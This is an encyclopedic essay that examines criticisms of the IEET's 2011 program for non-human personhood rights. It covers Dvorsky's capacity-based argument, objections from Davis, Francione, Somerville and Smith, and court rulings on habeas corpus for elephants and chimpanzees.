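# Criticisms of the IEET Rights of Non-Human Persons Program and Its Transhumanist Framing

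## What the program proposed and how its argument works

The Rights of Non-Human Persons Program is a campaign for human-level legal rights for animals with complex minds. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an American think tank, announced it on 11 February 2011, with great apes, cetaceans (whales and dolphins), elephants and parrots as the first candidates. Its premise is that mental capacities such as self-awareness make a being a person, whatever its species. George Dvorsky, the Canadian futurist and bioethicist who founded and led the program, expected the same reasoning to eventually cover advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

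### The institute and its transhumanist background

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the institute in 2004, according to the IEET's *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024), and Hughes is its executive director. The institute calls its outlook "technoprogressive", meaning that technology can make people freer and happier if it is safe and everyone has fair access to it. Much of its work concerns human enhancement, such as longer healthy lives and improved memory. This places it close to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to change and extend human capacities, although not everyone who writes for the institute accepts the label "transhumanist".

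The program's concern for chimpanzees fits a view that transhumanists already held, that a mind can matter morally whatever sort of body it has. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes the declaration that the World Transhumanist Association adopted on its formation in 1998, which "advocates the well-being of all sentience" and mentions artificial intellects and non-human animals alongside humans. Hughes later reported a survey in which 70% of the association's members supported human rights for robots that think and feel like people and pose no threat. In *When the Turing Test is not enough*, a talk he gave in 2010, before the program existed, Dvorsky told his audience that looking for persons outside the human species is transhumanist by definition.

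The IEET (2011) announced the new program as part of an older one, Rights of the Person, which Kristi Scott managed. Scott described history as the gradual inclusion of marginalized people, and the species barrier as the next line to cross. Hughes presented the program as a continuation of the institute's defence of human rights.

### The 2011 mission statement

In its mission statement, the IEET appealed to advances in neuroscience and other fields and named the four groups of animals as examples of creatures that show the traits of a person. It listed these traits as self-awareness, intentionality (roughly, acting with aims in mind), creativity, symbolic communication "and many others", but did not specify how many of them a being needs, or how much of each. It concluded that there is a "moral and legal imperative" to extend human rights to "all beings with those characteristics".

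The institute proposed fewer rights than the phrase "human-level" suggests, and did not include voting or owning property. It held that non-human persons should live at liberty, and that nobody should enslave them, torture them, experiment on them, confine them without good reason or put them in danger of an unnatural death. It added a right to live in their natural habitat or, where that is impossible, to have the best possible life in captivity, for instance in a sanctuary. Nearly all of this requires people only to leave the animals alone, except the provision for captivity, which requires someone to supply something. The practical effects would still be large. In a 2012 io9 article, *When does an animal count as a person?*, Dvorsky explained that such protections would cover hunting as well as confinement in zoos and water parks.

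The program set itself four tasks:

- to refine the definition of personhood and the criteria sufficient for recognising a non-human person;
- to support research in neuroscience on the mental processes that give rise to personhood;
- to persuade the public that some animals are persons;
- to produce evidence and arguments for the cause and for like-minded groups.

The program is a plan for research and persuasion and includes no lawsuit or draft law. Awkwardly, the institute proposed to work out the criteria of personhood after it had already decided that apes, cetaceans, elephants and parrots meet them. Dvorsky went further in the announcement, calling it "increasingly clear" that some animals "meet the criteria of legal personhood".

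### Moral persons, legal persons and sentient beings

That last remark conflates two meanings of "person". A moral person is a being to whom others owe the strongest moral protections, such as a right to life. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights. A company is a legal person, but nobody thinks that dissolving it wrongs it in the way that killing wrongs a human being. Glenn, in *What Is a Person?*, adds a metaphysical sense and warns that the word's significance depends on the sense intended.

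A being can also have the moral status without the legal one. Riddle (2014), in *Evolving Notions of Nonhuman Personhood*, describes the case of Matthew Hiasl Pan, a chimpanzee whom traders abducted from Sierra Leone in 1982 and who ended up in an Austrian shelter. When the shelter faced bankruptcy in 2007, his friends tried to set up a fund for his care. The Austrian courts held that Matthew was an asset of the shelter, and so could neither receive money nor have a guardian to receive it for him. An appeal to the European Court of Human Rights failed. Riddle thinks Matthew plainly had the capacities that matter morally, but they did not help him in court. The American lawyer Wise explains the importance of legal status by citing the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that a legal right always involves two legal persons, which means that an animal the law classes as a thing cannot have one.

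The program therefore needs to connect its moral claim to its legal one. Riddle supplies part of the connection. She argues that moral standing is necessary for legal personhood, because courts exist to redress harm and only something with moral standing can suffer harm. Companies fit this account only because she treats them as groups of human beings. She also insists that legal standing is a matter of social choice, which makes the connection look weaker than it seems in the mission statement. A legislature can create a legal person without finding it self-aware, and a court that finds an animal self-aware does not have to call it a person.

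Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Many animals that would struggle to show symbolic communication probably have it. Riddle treats sentience as a threshold for moral standing. Based on the research she cites, she holds that crabs and lobsters have limited moral standing and that people owe them a duty of care. But she doubts that sentience alone amounts to full personhood, for which she looks at self-awareness, agency and social relationships. Dvorsky takes a similar position. In a reply to critics that the IEET published in May 2011, he wrote that all creatures capable of suffering need protection, but he reserved human-level rights for those with more sophisticated minds.

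### The argument in four steps

The institute never set its case out as a list of premises. Put together from the mission statement and from what Dvorsky wrote and said elsewhere, it goes like this:

1. A being is a person if it has certain mental capacities.
2. Some non-human animals have those capacities.
3. Those animals should receive human-level rights first, and others should follow.
4. The same test applies to any being at all, machines included.

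The argument's first step is criteria-based personhood, the view that capacities, not species, decide who is a person. The mission statement depends on this view throughout, but Dvorsky gave a fuller version in his 2012 article for io9. There he recommended bioethicist Joseph Fletcher's list of fifteen attributes, which includes self-control, a sense of past and future, curiosity and concern for others. He acknowledged that by Fletcher's list a human being with no brain activity is not a person. Critics of this step include defenders of human exceptionalism, who hold that every human being has a special moral status simply by being human, and others who distrust any checklist of capacities.

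The second step is a claim about animals, which the mission statement makes explicitly but without citing a study. Riddle reports that elephants, chimpanzees, dolphins and magpies behave in front of a mirror as if they know that the reflection is their own, the usual experimental sign of self-awareness. Elephants did so once researchers gave them a mirror eight feet square. She points out that because the test relies on sight, it may miss self-awareness in animals such as dogs and bears, which depend more on smell. Dvorsky relied on the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, whose signatories held that non-human animals have the brain structures and chemistry for conscious states and can behave intentionally. The declaration is good support for sentience but much weaker support for personhood as the program defines it, since a creature can be conscious without being self-aware or creative.

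The mission statement contains only half of step three. In it, the IEET claimed rights for the animals it named, and the word "including" left room for more. The idea of a sequence comes from Dvorsky's reply of May 2011. He wrote for the IEET that personhood follows "a spectrum based on capacities", and he expected whole new sets of animals to join over time. He chose the first animals partly for a moral reason, because he thought them more open to emotional and existential distress than others, and partly for a tactical one, because the public first had to accept the concept of a non-human person. Animal-rights advocates object that this step leaves every other sentient animal as property. Parrots are in the mission statement, but Dvorsky left them out when he named the starting group in May 2011 and again when he described the program in 2013.

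Dvorsky supplied the fourth step, which extends the argument to machines. The examples in the mission statement and the beneficiaries mentioned in the four tasks are all animals, though the phrase "all beings with those characteristics" is wide enough to include a machine. Dvorsky mentioned advanced AI in passing in the May 2011 reply. In io9's *Peter Singer and David Brin to speak at animal personhood conference*, from 2013, he said explicitly that the program was also looking ahead to a time when AI and robots would need the status of persons, to protect them from abuse and to make them accountable.

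Dvorsky set out the theory behind this in the 2010 talk, where he argued for what he called cognitive functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what a brain does. On this view, if scientists can identify the processes that produce awareness in a human brain, they can look for the same processes in an artificial one. He did not think the robots of the day had such processes. He told the audience that a person could kick BigDog, a four-legged walking robot, as much as they liked, because there was nobody inside to suffer. He also distrusted the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, because it measures behaviour and does not prove feeling.

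Critics of machine personhood attack this fourth step, as do critics of uplift, the proposal to alter animals so that they have human-like intelligence. The step is hard to reject on its own because it follows almost directly from the first. Anyone who agrees that capacities alone make a person must agree that a machine with those capacities would be one. Critics can still question whether a machine could ever have those capacities, and whether capacities alone do make a person.

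### The Yale conference and the journal issue

The program's most visible project was a conference, Personhood Beyond the Human, at Yale University from 6 to 8 December 2013. The IEET organised it with Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, Animal Ethics Group, and Technology and Ethics Group. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose *Animal Liberation* helped to start the modern animal-rights movement, gave the opening keynote, "Who is a person? A Non-Speciesist Answer". The other keynote speaker was Steven Wise, the founder of the Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues for the release of captive animals.

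The philosopher Samir Chopra also spoke about what personhood for artificial agents can teach about animal rights, in a talk the institute posted as IEET's *Personhood Beyond the Human*. The novelist David Brin closed the conference with an argument for uplift that, according to Dvorsky's account for the IEET, bothered many attendees. Dvorsky also reported that several speakers preferred sentience to any more demanding test of personhood, so the program's first premise was disputed at its own event.

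The institute's journal, now the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* (JEET), followed with a special issue, *NonHuman Personhood* (2014), published on 30 September. It has an introduction by Dvorsky and eight articles, on subjects from Aristotle to whether a robot can pursue the good. Dvorsky (2014), in *Introduction*, wrote that very little had changed in how people treat animals in the nearly four decades since Singer's book. The editors also included opponents. Karen Davis (2014) of United Poultry Concerns, an advocacy group for domestic fowl, discussed the "provocative elitism" of talk about animal persons in *Animal Personhood*, and asked how animals could compete for human regard with machines that enthusiasts already call smarter than people.

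### A separate organisation with a similar name

The Nonhuman Rights Project is easy to confuse with the IEET's program, and Dvorsky distinguished the two in both of his io9 articles. Lori Marino, the neuroscientist who was the project's science director, spoke at the Yale conference, and the project favoured much the same species as the institute. Cook's *Yale to host conference on non-human personhood* listed the project as a sponsor of the conference, but the IEET described it as an official endorser. The IEET's description is more reliable because the institute helped organise the conference.

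Their methods and aims differ. Wise's group goes to court on behalf of particular animals and asks judges to recognise a right to bodily liberty. Judges had dismissed its first suits, brought for several chimpanzees, just before the Yale conference. Wise told the audience there that one judge had praised the argument but ruled against him. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *A unique and vital mission* describes an organisation "dedicated solely to securing rights for nonhuman animals", which excludes machines. A criticism of Wise's lawsuits therefore applies to the IEET only where the two share a premise, chiefly the claim that certain mental capacities entitle an animal to liberty.

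### Whether the program is still active

The program appears to be dormant. In its 2024 report, the IEET described its focus as human enhancement and AI and did not list the program. The IEET site now describes the institute's work as covering health and longevity, global democracy and security, and political empowerment. *Research built on real collaboration*, which describes the IEET's current partnerships, does not mention non-human persons either. None of these sources announces a closure, and it is unclear whether the institute formally ended the program or let it lapse.

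Although the campaign has ended, the 2024 report still favours a broader idea of who counts as a person, which would cover "all sentient beings". This standard is lower than the one the institute set in 2011, and its wording would include hens as readily as chimpanzees.

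## The objection that choosing a few species abandons the rest

Some of the program's first critics thought that it offered animals too little. In May 2011, three months after the launch, Dvorsky answered an article that made this complaint. The surviving text of his reply does not name the article, so his summary is the only available record of its case. He listed three objections:

- Sentient animals outside the chosen species would remain property.
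- A new hierarchy would replace the old one.
- Experiments on animals would increase.

The first two are related. If the law frees chimpanzees because they are self-aware, it suggests that owning hens is acceptable because nobody has shown that hens are self-aware.

### Dvorsky's reply

Writing for the IEET, Dvorsky briefly answered the third objection by denying that "sentient non-persons" would become "open season" for experimenters. He compared the worry to the human exceptionalists' fear that rights for animals would devalue human life. He was right that granting rights to some species does not justify unrestricted experiments on the others, but the objection is a prediction about what people would do. A laboratory that can no longer use chimpanzees might turn to monkeys or pigs, and his only answer was a general commitment to protect every creature that can suffer.

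He conceded much of the other two objections. He wrote that extending rights to animals is an "iterative process" that has to "involve a hierarchical approach". He defended this approach as a way to win public acceptance first and add species later. He also argued that animals differ in their capacity to suffer, and that animal-rights groups' earlier strategies had "utterly and completely failed".

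These arguments explain why some animals should go first, but they give much less reason to think that the rest will follow. Because Dvorsky tied the list's growth to mental capacities, an animal that never shows them is never added. For animals in general he promised "legal protections", which are weaker than personhood and compatible with remaining property. The IEET's mission statement is more open because it refers to criteria "sufficient" for personhood, and an animal could fail to meet those and still be a person. But Dvorsky's phrase "sentient non-persons" does exclude some sentient animals from personhood.

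Dvorsky's claim about earlier failures is overstated. Although the law professor Richard Cupp opposes animal personhood, his *A Dubious Grail* (2007) records that cruelty to animals was a felony in only fifteen American states in 1994 and in forty-one by the time he wrote. Dvorsky could fairly answer that such laws barely touch the largest uses of animals. Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* notes that a 2019 federal cruelty law exempts "customary and normal" farming practices.

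### Davis's case against ranking animals

Karen Davis, who kept a chicken sanctuary for nearly thirty years, developed the hierarchy objection most fully, first in her talk at the Yale conference and then in print. *The Provocative Elitism of “Personhood” for Nonhuman Creatures* (Davis, 2014) criticises the Great Ape Project and the Nonhuman Rights Project. The Great Ape Project is named after a 1993 book in which Paola Cavalieri and Peter Singer proposed admitting all great apes to a "community of equals" with humans. The IEET appears in the paper only as the journal's publisher and an organiser of the conference. Davis never mentions its program, so her arguments apply to it only where it works the same way as those two projects.

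Davis calls work on behalf of apes legitimate as long as it does not disadvantage other animals. She rejects a single scale of intelligence with humans at the top, apes next and chickens near the bottom. She relies on Lesley Rogers, a specialist in bird behaviour, who argues that there are many intelligences and no one criterion can measure them. Davis's main example is birds. Scientists long assumed that most of a bird's brain merely coordinated instincts, until 2005, when an international group proposed renaming its parts, citing evidence that most of it processes information much as the human cortex does. According to research Davis cites, chickens recognise individuals, know their standing in the flock and draw inferences about rank. Rogers also describes a scientist who found signs of self-awareness in pigeons and then insisted that no bird behaviour could indicate self-awareness.

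Davis's argument contains a tension, because she defends chickens with evidence of their cleverness while denying that cleverness should decide anything. Dvorsky could accept all her evidence and add hens to the list. The pigeon story is a stronger objection to his position, because if researchers dismiss whatever an unfavoured species achieves, new evidence may not lead to new species being added.

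Davis also argues that tests of intelligence favour bodies like ours. In the 1970s and 1980s, chimpanzees that used American Sign Language seemed to have a mental advantage over all other animals. Researchers had chosen signing because chimpanzees' bodies are unsuited to speech, but signing requires hands, so an animal with fins, hooves or claws could not sign however much it understood. This is a good objection to treating sign language as a mark of personhood. It has less force against the IEET, because three of its four starting groups have no hands. But the IEET's list of traits includes "symbolic communication", and people recognise symbols most easily when they resemble human ones.

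Davis read the Yale audience a passage about a hen called Freddaflower to show what a bird's sense of self might look like. She reprinted the passage in *Personhood Beyond the Human Conference at Yale University* (Davis, 2014). Freddaflower used to stand before a full-length mirror and preen, and Davis thought the hen recognized herself. This is weak evidence, since a bird that took the reflection for another hen might also have preened. The elephant Happy provided stronger evidence when, as Reason describes, she looked in a mirror and touched her trunk to an "x" painted on her forehead.

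Davis's point about experiments applies more directly to the program. She fears that animals outside the favoured group will have to "prove" themselves through decades of painful and demeaning tests. Even the friendlier research troubles her. The parrot Alex, known for using English words, did most of his work in windowless basements, where by her account the researchers treated him more like a kindergarten child than an adult. The IEET wanted more neuroscience on personhood but opposed experiments on non-human persons. If it takes a harmful experiment to establish that an animal is a person, the experiment has already wronged that animal. Dvorsky's reply does not address this problem, because he was answering a claim about animals already left out. The program could have avoided it by supporting only observation and harmless tests, but its mission statement contains no such limit.

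Davis's final objection is to equating animals' minds with those of children or intellectually disabled people. Singer ranks chimpanzees with intellectually disabled humans, and other advocates win sympathy for pigs by likening them to toddlers. Davis thinks these comparisons misrepresent the animals. A toddler could not survive in a forest or keep a society going, while an adult cockatoo finds food, raises young and manages relations with its flock. A hen with chicks, she writes, does not think like a six-year-old: "She thinks like a mother hen." Davis accepts that the law should protect animals and vulnerable humans together, since neither can assert their own rights, and objects only to the idea that their minds are equivalent. Her objection is persuasive against Singer and against Steven Wise, who according to Cupp treats clever animals as functionally analogous to children and incompetent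 adults. The IEET's mission statement, however, makes no such comparison.

### Francione's case for sentience alone

Davis asks advocates to stop ranking animals. The legal scholar Gary Francione would replace the ranking with a rule that any sentient being is a person and nobody may own it. He calls his position abolitionist because it would end all use of animals. He criticizes nearly the whole field of animal ethics, including Singer, and the same reasoning applies to the IEET's program.

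Part of the argument is about property. In an essay for The Philosopher, Francione compares a dog with a mobile phone. The owner decides how much either is worth, and may pamper the dog or have it killed. He argues that welfare laws do not change this, because they take the use of animals for granted and forbid only the suffering that the use does not require. For instance, American slaughterhouses must stun large animals before hoisting them, but this rule also protects the owner's money, because a conscious animal thrashing on a hook injures workers and damages the carcass. On this view, a program that frees apes and leaves pigs as property has done nothing for the pigs, even if it improves the rules on how to keep them.

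Francione then argues that sentience should be enough for personhood. He asks the reader to imagine Fred, a happy man with late-stage dementia who lives entirely in the present. Nobody thinks that Fred may be killed for his organs. If a person needs a sense of the future, then Sara, who can plan one minute ahead, might be a person while Fred is not. Francione asks at which second between the two cases personhood begins, and he thinks any answer is arbitrary. He says a conscious being already has an interest in reaching its next second of consciousness, and so in staying alive.

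The example of Fred is powerful, but the argument from seconds proves less than Francione wants. A difference can be real without having a sharp boundary, like the difference between a child and an adult. One can also dispute whether consciousness implies an interest in continuing to live, because a creature might enjoy each moment without wanting another. But defenders of the program would still have to explain why Fred is safe, and they cannot do so by pointing to his capacities.

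Francione also objects on practical grounds that people have long known how closely great apes resemble humans, yet still exploit them. In the Abolitionist Approach's *Only Sentience Matters* (2012), he concludes that proving animals to be "like us" is a game the animals can never win. He also answers the charge that his own rule creates a hierarchy, with sentient things above the rest. He argues that a rock has no interests, so excluding it wrongs nobody. The program cannot defend its own exclusions this way, because its "sentient non-persons" do have interests.

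Wise was drawn to this position. In a passage that Cupp quotes, he wrote that if he were "Chief Justice of the Universe", he might make the capacity to suffer sufficient for personhood. He settled for a more demanding test because he expected judges to balk at the consequences of the simpler one. Dvorsky argued for proceeding in stages on similar practical grounds, but he added a moral claim.

### Whether cleverer animals suffer more

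Dvorsky wrote that "a strong case can be made" that the first species on the list are more vulnerable to emotional and existential distress, but he did not make that case in his reply. Without that claim, the order of the list would have only tactical reasons behind it.

The best support for choosing a few species is that an animal that can remember, expect and mourn can suffer in ways that a simpler one cannot. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher who made suffering the test of moral concern, drew a similar distinction between humans and animals, which he said lack our "long-protracted anticipations of future misery", as The Philosopher quotes him. If elephants grieve for their dead, solitary confinement may harm an elephant more than an animal that lives alone by nature.

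This shows that a complex mind adds kinds of suffering, but not that it suffers more in total. Understanding can also relieve distress. A person who knows that a painful treatment will end in an hour can bear it better than an animal that doesn't know it will end. There is also no obvious reason why a burn or a broken leg should hurt a clever animal more. Species outside the list also show distress over others, since Davis cites studies in which mother hens showed stress when they saw their chicks under stress. She also quotes the ethologist Marc Bekoff, who thinks it is dangerous to believe that smarter animals suffer more because this gives people an excuse to mistreat the others.

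Even if Dvorsky was right about the suffering, that would only justify helping elephants before hens, not giving elephants a right to liberty while hens get just better treatment, which is the division his critics object to. If the aim is to reduce suffering, the number of animals affected also matters. Francione estimates that about 80 billion land animals are killed for food each year, and hardly any of them belong to the four groups the IEET chose.

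### What the courts have decided

Dvorsky promised that the staged approach would "get the job done where other attempts have failed". The closest thing to a test of that promise is the Nonhuman Rights Project's litigation, which began with clever species, as he recommended. The project relies mainly on habeas corpus, a legal procedure in which a prisoner, or someone acting for them, asks a court to end an unlawful detention.

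The best-known case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled against her 5–2. The majority held that an animal's intelligence and autonomy do not determine whether habeas corpus applies, since the writ protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights", as quoted in *Reason*. The majority also worried about how a ruling for Happy would affect pet owners and service animals. Judges Wilson and Rivera dissented because they thought Happy had a right to liberty whether or not she was a legal person, according to *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood* (Prall, 2025).

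Colorado's Supreme Court went further in January 2025, in a case about five elderly African elephants at a Colorado Springs zoo. It ruled 6–0 that no animal can use habeas corpus, however "cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated" it may be.

Most rulings in 2026 have gone the same way. In July the Michigan Supreme Court denied an appeal on behalf of a group of zoo chimpanzees (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard it, citing scientific evidence that chimpanzees can "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn" (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*). On 5 October a three-judge panel in Pennsylvania rejected a petition for five elephants that belong to the Pittsburgh Zoo. Kunselman wrote for the court that "chattels have no right to the Great Writ" (2026,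 *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*). Chattels are movable property. The panel adopted the reasoning of the trial judge, who had used a state law and dictionaries to conclude that "person" does not include an elephant. The trial judge had also declined to leave that question for a full hearing on the merits. The panel's decision does not bind later courts.

The Hawaii case is still undecided. In January 2026, an appeals court there ruled against Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who have lived for decades in a 1.5-acre enclosure at the Honolulu Zoo. The state's Supreme Court agreed in June to review the decision (McKay, 2026, *Hawaii’s Highest Court Agrees To Hear Elephants’ Bid for Freedom*). In October, Eugene M. Fahey, a former judge of New York's highest court, filed a brief supporting the elephants (Fahey, 2026, *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene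 M. Fahey*). By mid-November, the court had heard the argument that the two have a right to liberty and should move to a sanctuary, according to blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026).

The IEET brought none of these cases, and a defeat in court is weak evidence of whether a legislature or the public would accept its proposals. The judges' reasons are more informative. In New York, Colorado and Pennsylvania, the animals lost because they were not human, not because the evidence about their minds was too thin, so the further research that the program wanted would not have helped them. Still, arguments from mental capacity have persuaded a few judges. Welch relied on the science of chimpanzee minds, and Rivera's dissent stressed Happy's capacity for self-determination.

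The losses do not prove Francione or Davis right either, since a court that rejects an elephant's case because she is not human would reject a hen's for the same reason. Their central prediction, that success for a few species would leave the others worse off, remains untested in the United States because those few species have not yet won rights there.

Some legal victories for animals elsewhere did not follow the IEET's model. The closest to it came in Argentina, where a court recognised an orangutan named Sandra as a "non-human person", according to a news report quoted in the Journal of Medical Ethics blog's *A Bit More on Nonhuman Persons* (2014). But when the Islamabad High Court ruled for a mistreated elephant in 2020, it referred to a right belonging to "each animal", and Ecuador's Constitutional Court relied on the rights of nature in 2022. Reason reports both rulings, along with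 the only American decision to treat animals as legal persons in even a limited sense. In that case, a federal court in Ohio accepted the hippopotamuses descended from Pablo Escobar's private herd in Colombia as "interested persons" so that their lawyers could question two experts, though nobody had argued that hippopotamuses were especially intelligent.

Prall proposes a different gradual approach. He argues that American law should begin by giving all sentient animals a few basic rights, such as bodily integrity and some degree of liberty, fitted to the needs of each species, and that legal personhood may follow later. This plan may be no easier to win in court, but it undercuts Dvorsky's claim that a gradual approach has to be hierarchical, because the law could add rights over time instead of adding species.

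## The dispute over deciding personhood by mental capacities

Prall's plan would still need a reason why an animal has rights at all. The IEET's reason was criteria-based personhood, which tests whether a being is a person by whether it has certain mental capacities. Critics object that science cannot detect persons, that ranking minds endangers the weakest human beings, and that only beings with duties can have rights. Most were writing about Singer, Hughes or the Nonhuman Rights Project, not the IEET's program, but their objections apply to any view that relies on this test.

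### Whether science can find persons

Lori Gruen, a philosopher at Wesleyan University, spoke at the program's own conference at Yale. By the IEET's account, she said that fairness requires people to extend their concern to others with similar capacities, but that "there can't be scientific proof that personhood exists in great apes". Personhood is a normative concept, meaning that it concerns how people ought to treat a being. An experiment can show that a chimpanzee plans ahead, but not that planning ahead entitles it to liberty.

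The IEET passed over the difference between scientific and moral questions when it cited neuroscience as making it "increasingly obvious" that humans cannot ignore the rights of non-human persons. Neuroscientists can look for the processes behind self-awareness, but whether self-awareness makes a being a person is a moral question that brain scans cannot answer.

At Yale, Lori Marino held up a stack of scientists' affidavits the size of a phone book, attesting that chimpanzees have a sense of self, awareness of others, "mental time travel" and the ability to solve complex problems. The affidavits are good evidence that chimpanzees have these capacities, but they too fail to show that the law should make those capacities the test for personhood, because science can raise that ethical question but not answer it. The philosopher Thomas White, who argues that dolphins and whales meet the criteria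 for personhood, chose his words more carefully in Scientific American's *Nonhuman Personhood Rights (and Wrongs)*, where he said that scientific progress "regularly raises important ethical questions".

Gruen thought apes' capacity to suffer mattered more than any special ability, and she was not arguing against protecting them. Her point also counts against the program's opponents, since no biologist could discover that only humans are persons. The program can use research to show which animals have which capacities, but it needs a moral argument to support the claim that those capacities make an animal a person. The contributors to its own journal did not agree on one.

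Riddle describes the region between person and thing as a "fuzzy set", a category with no sharp edge. She warns that people have a conflict of interest in drawing the line, because they will bear the duties that follow. Her criteria include social relationships, but one of the species she reviews, the octopus, is a good problem solver that is not social. She does not settle whether such an animal can be a person.

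In *What Is A Person And How Can We Be Sure?*, the psychologist Schwartz (2014) begins with a case that nobody would dispute and asks which features it could lose before people stopped calling it a person. This case is a language-user whose life consists of deliberate actions that add up to an intelligible story. An action is deliberate if the agent has a goal, knows what it is and has chosen to pursue it. A full person can act for pleasure, out of self-interest, for the sake of beauty or truth, or because something is right. Schwartz thinks that his dog Banjo acts deliberately but doubts that Banjo has ethics.

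These criteria give different results. Riddle would exclude a machine that felt nothing, however well it reasoned, because she thinks only a being with feelings can be harmed. Schwartz allows for "manufactured persons" and does not treat the possibility that a robot might lack pleasure and pain as a bar. He gives chimpanzees "a sort of primitive status" because they apparently lack language, and says he has too little evidence about dolphins. Hughes set a simpler standard in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. According to Glenn's *Review of Citizen Cyborg* (2005), his minimum was self-awareness, which she thought too subjective to verify objectively.

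Disagreement about robots and octopuses would matter less if everyone agreed about the program's first candidates, but Schwartz suspects only that they "fill out some of the paradigm case". Since nobody can prove that something is a person, he proposes treating a being as one whenever there are strong grounds to, until evidence shows otherwise. This would let the program act without agreement and is more defensible than calling the matter obvious, but someone would still have to decide which grounds are strong.

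### Whether capacity tests threaten human equality

The bioethicist Margaret Somerville argued against animal personhood in January 2010, a year before the program began. *We must protect humans' special status* was a response to a newspaper article in which Marino had proposed personhood for some animals. Somerville condemned the slaughter of dolphins and the cruelty of factory farms, and objected only to personhood as the remedy.

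Part of Somerville's argument is that the word "person" now marks human beings as special. She wrote that if it covered animals too, people would have to treat both groups alike, so a society that allows euthanasia for animals would have to allow it for humans. This does not follow, because two beings can share a right to life without sharing every other right. The IEET did not seek voting rights for elephants, for example. Somerville also notes that companies are already legal persons, and this has not made human beings seem any less special.

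Her better argument contrasts two ways of deciding who is a person. Under a "status approach", every human being is a person simply by being human. Under an "attribute approach", a being must meet some standard, and human beings who don't meet it are not persons. She cites Singer, who accepts that babies and some seriously mentally disabled people are not persons and so lack a right to life. Singer gave the opening keynote at the program's conference, so one cannot dismiss her worry as a caricature of what supporters of capacity tests believe.

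Wesley J. Smith, a writer on bioethics and a prominent defender of human exceptionalism, made a similar argument against Dvorsky's 2010 talk on machine minds. In First Things' *Transhumanism*, he wrote that measuring people's worth "individual-by-individual, moment-by-moment" would end universal human rights. If people hold rights because of what their minds can do, an injury or illness could take them away. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005) adds that moral value would depend on "who has the power to decide".

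According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, most of the philosophers who tied moral status to intellect wanted to change how people treat animals or fetuses. Few meant to lower the standing of disabled people, an effect the entry calls "a kind of philosophical blowback".

In a 2006 post on his blog, Sentient Developments, Dvorsky replied to an article in which Smith had written that human life has ultimate value "simply and merely because it is human". Dvorsky called this an empty tautology. He thought a religious idea lay behind it, even when it was put in secular language, and he compared talk of human dignity to the nobility's belief in its blue blood.

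Dvorsky's charge of tautology is mistaken. "Humans matter because they are human" is a claim about what gives a being value, and it could be false. His own position, that self-aware beings matter because they are self-aware, has the same form. His complaint that Smith gave no reason was stronger. Smith's *American Journal of Bioethics Review of Secondhand Smoke* quotes the Yale bioethicist Stephen Latham, who reviewed Smith's blog and called human exceptionalism "a world-view, not an argument". But Latham also described Smith's beliefs as secular, which counts against Dvorsky's suspicion about religion.

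Andrews, Comstock and the other philosophers who filed a brief for two captive chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, make a better case against relying on species. In *Chimpanzee Rights*, they point out that current thinking has abandoned the idea that a species has an essence, so there is no fixed human nature on which to base personhood. They add that people have used the same kind of biological thinking to rank groups of humans. These arguments undermine the claim that species membership has deep moral meaning, but they are less effective against Somerville's practical point that a rule covering every human being doesn't require anyone to rank them.

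Dvorsky gave his other answer in his May 2011 reply for the IEET. He said it was "pernicious" to argue that human worth would fall if other species gained human-level rights, but he did not explain why. He was probably right that extending rights would not in itself lower human worth, since protecting an elephant does not reduce a child's protection. But Somerville and Smith mainly fear the rule by which the elephant qualifies. If personhood follows a spectrum of capacities, as Dvorsky believed, human beings also fall at different points on it.

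He did not explain in either place what makes a newborn, or an adult with a profound intellectual disability, a person. He ended the 2006 post with concern for every creature capable of conscious experience. That includes such newborns and adults, but it also includes every sentient animal, and he did not call all of those animals persons.

### What protects infants and severely disabled people

Hughes wrote more than Dvorsky about humans who are not persons. Hughes (2004) held in *Humanism for personhood* that fetuses and the brain-dead are not persons and that biological humanness is "irrelevant to personhood". He quoted John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that has reason and can "consider itself as itself". A newborn seems to fail this test, but Hughes did not mention newborns. He demanded rights for all humans and all persons, but did not explain why a human who is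 not a person should have rights.

In the published version of the essay, fetuses and the brain-dead are "lives without interests", but in the manuscript, *Humanism for Personhood, and against Human-Racism*, Hughes (2004) wrote instead that the interests of existing persons trump theirs. The difference matters for infants, who plainly have interests, such as avoiding pain. They are safe if only a lack of interests disqualifies a being, but much less safe if the interests of persons can override those of other beings.

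Hughes (2007) came closest to the problem three years later, in *Beyond Human Nature*. He observed that apes are not good at abstract reasoning or grammar, but neither are small children, people with dementia or people with developmental delays. He was attacking the idea of a distinct human nature, but the observation works equally well against any test of personhood that demands reasoning. He also praised consciousness, feeling and empathy along with reason, and an infant has some of these, but he presented them as traits society should encourage, not as conditions for having rights.

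His critics sometimes claim more than they can support. The Center for Bioethics and Culture wrote that his standard would "presumably" permit infanticide, an inference from the self-awareness test. Glenn, who also disliked his categories, reported only that he classed embryos, fetuses and the brain-dead as property.

The problem arises in Riddle's version even without a hostile reading. She likens the duty of care towards merely sentient animals to the duty owed to infants and people with severe developmental disabilities. She uses these humans to illustrate what people owe to a non-person, though she does not say that they are non-persons. Such a middle category can offer little security. The Hastings Center's *Might Chimpanzees Have Legal Rights* points out that French law recognises many animals as "living, sentient beings", yet most of them remain property.

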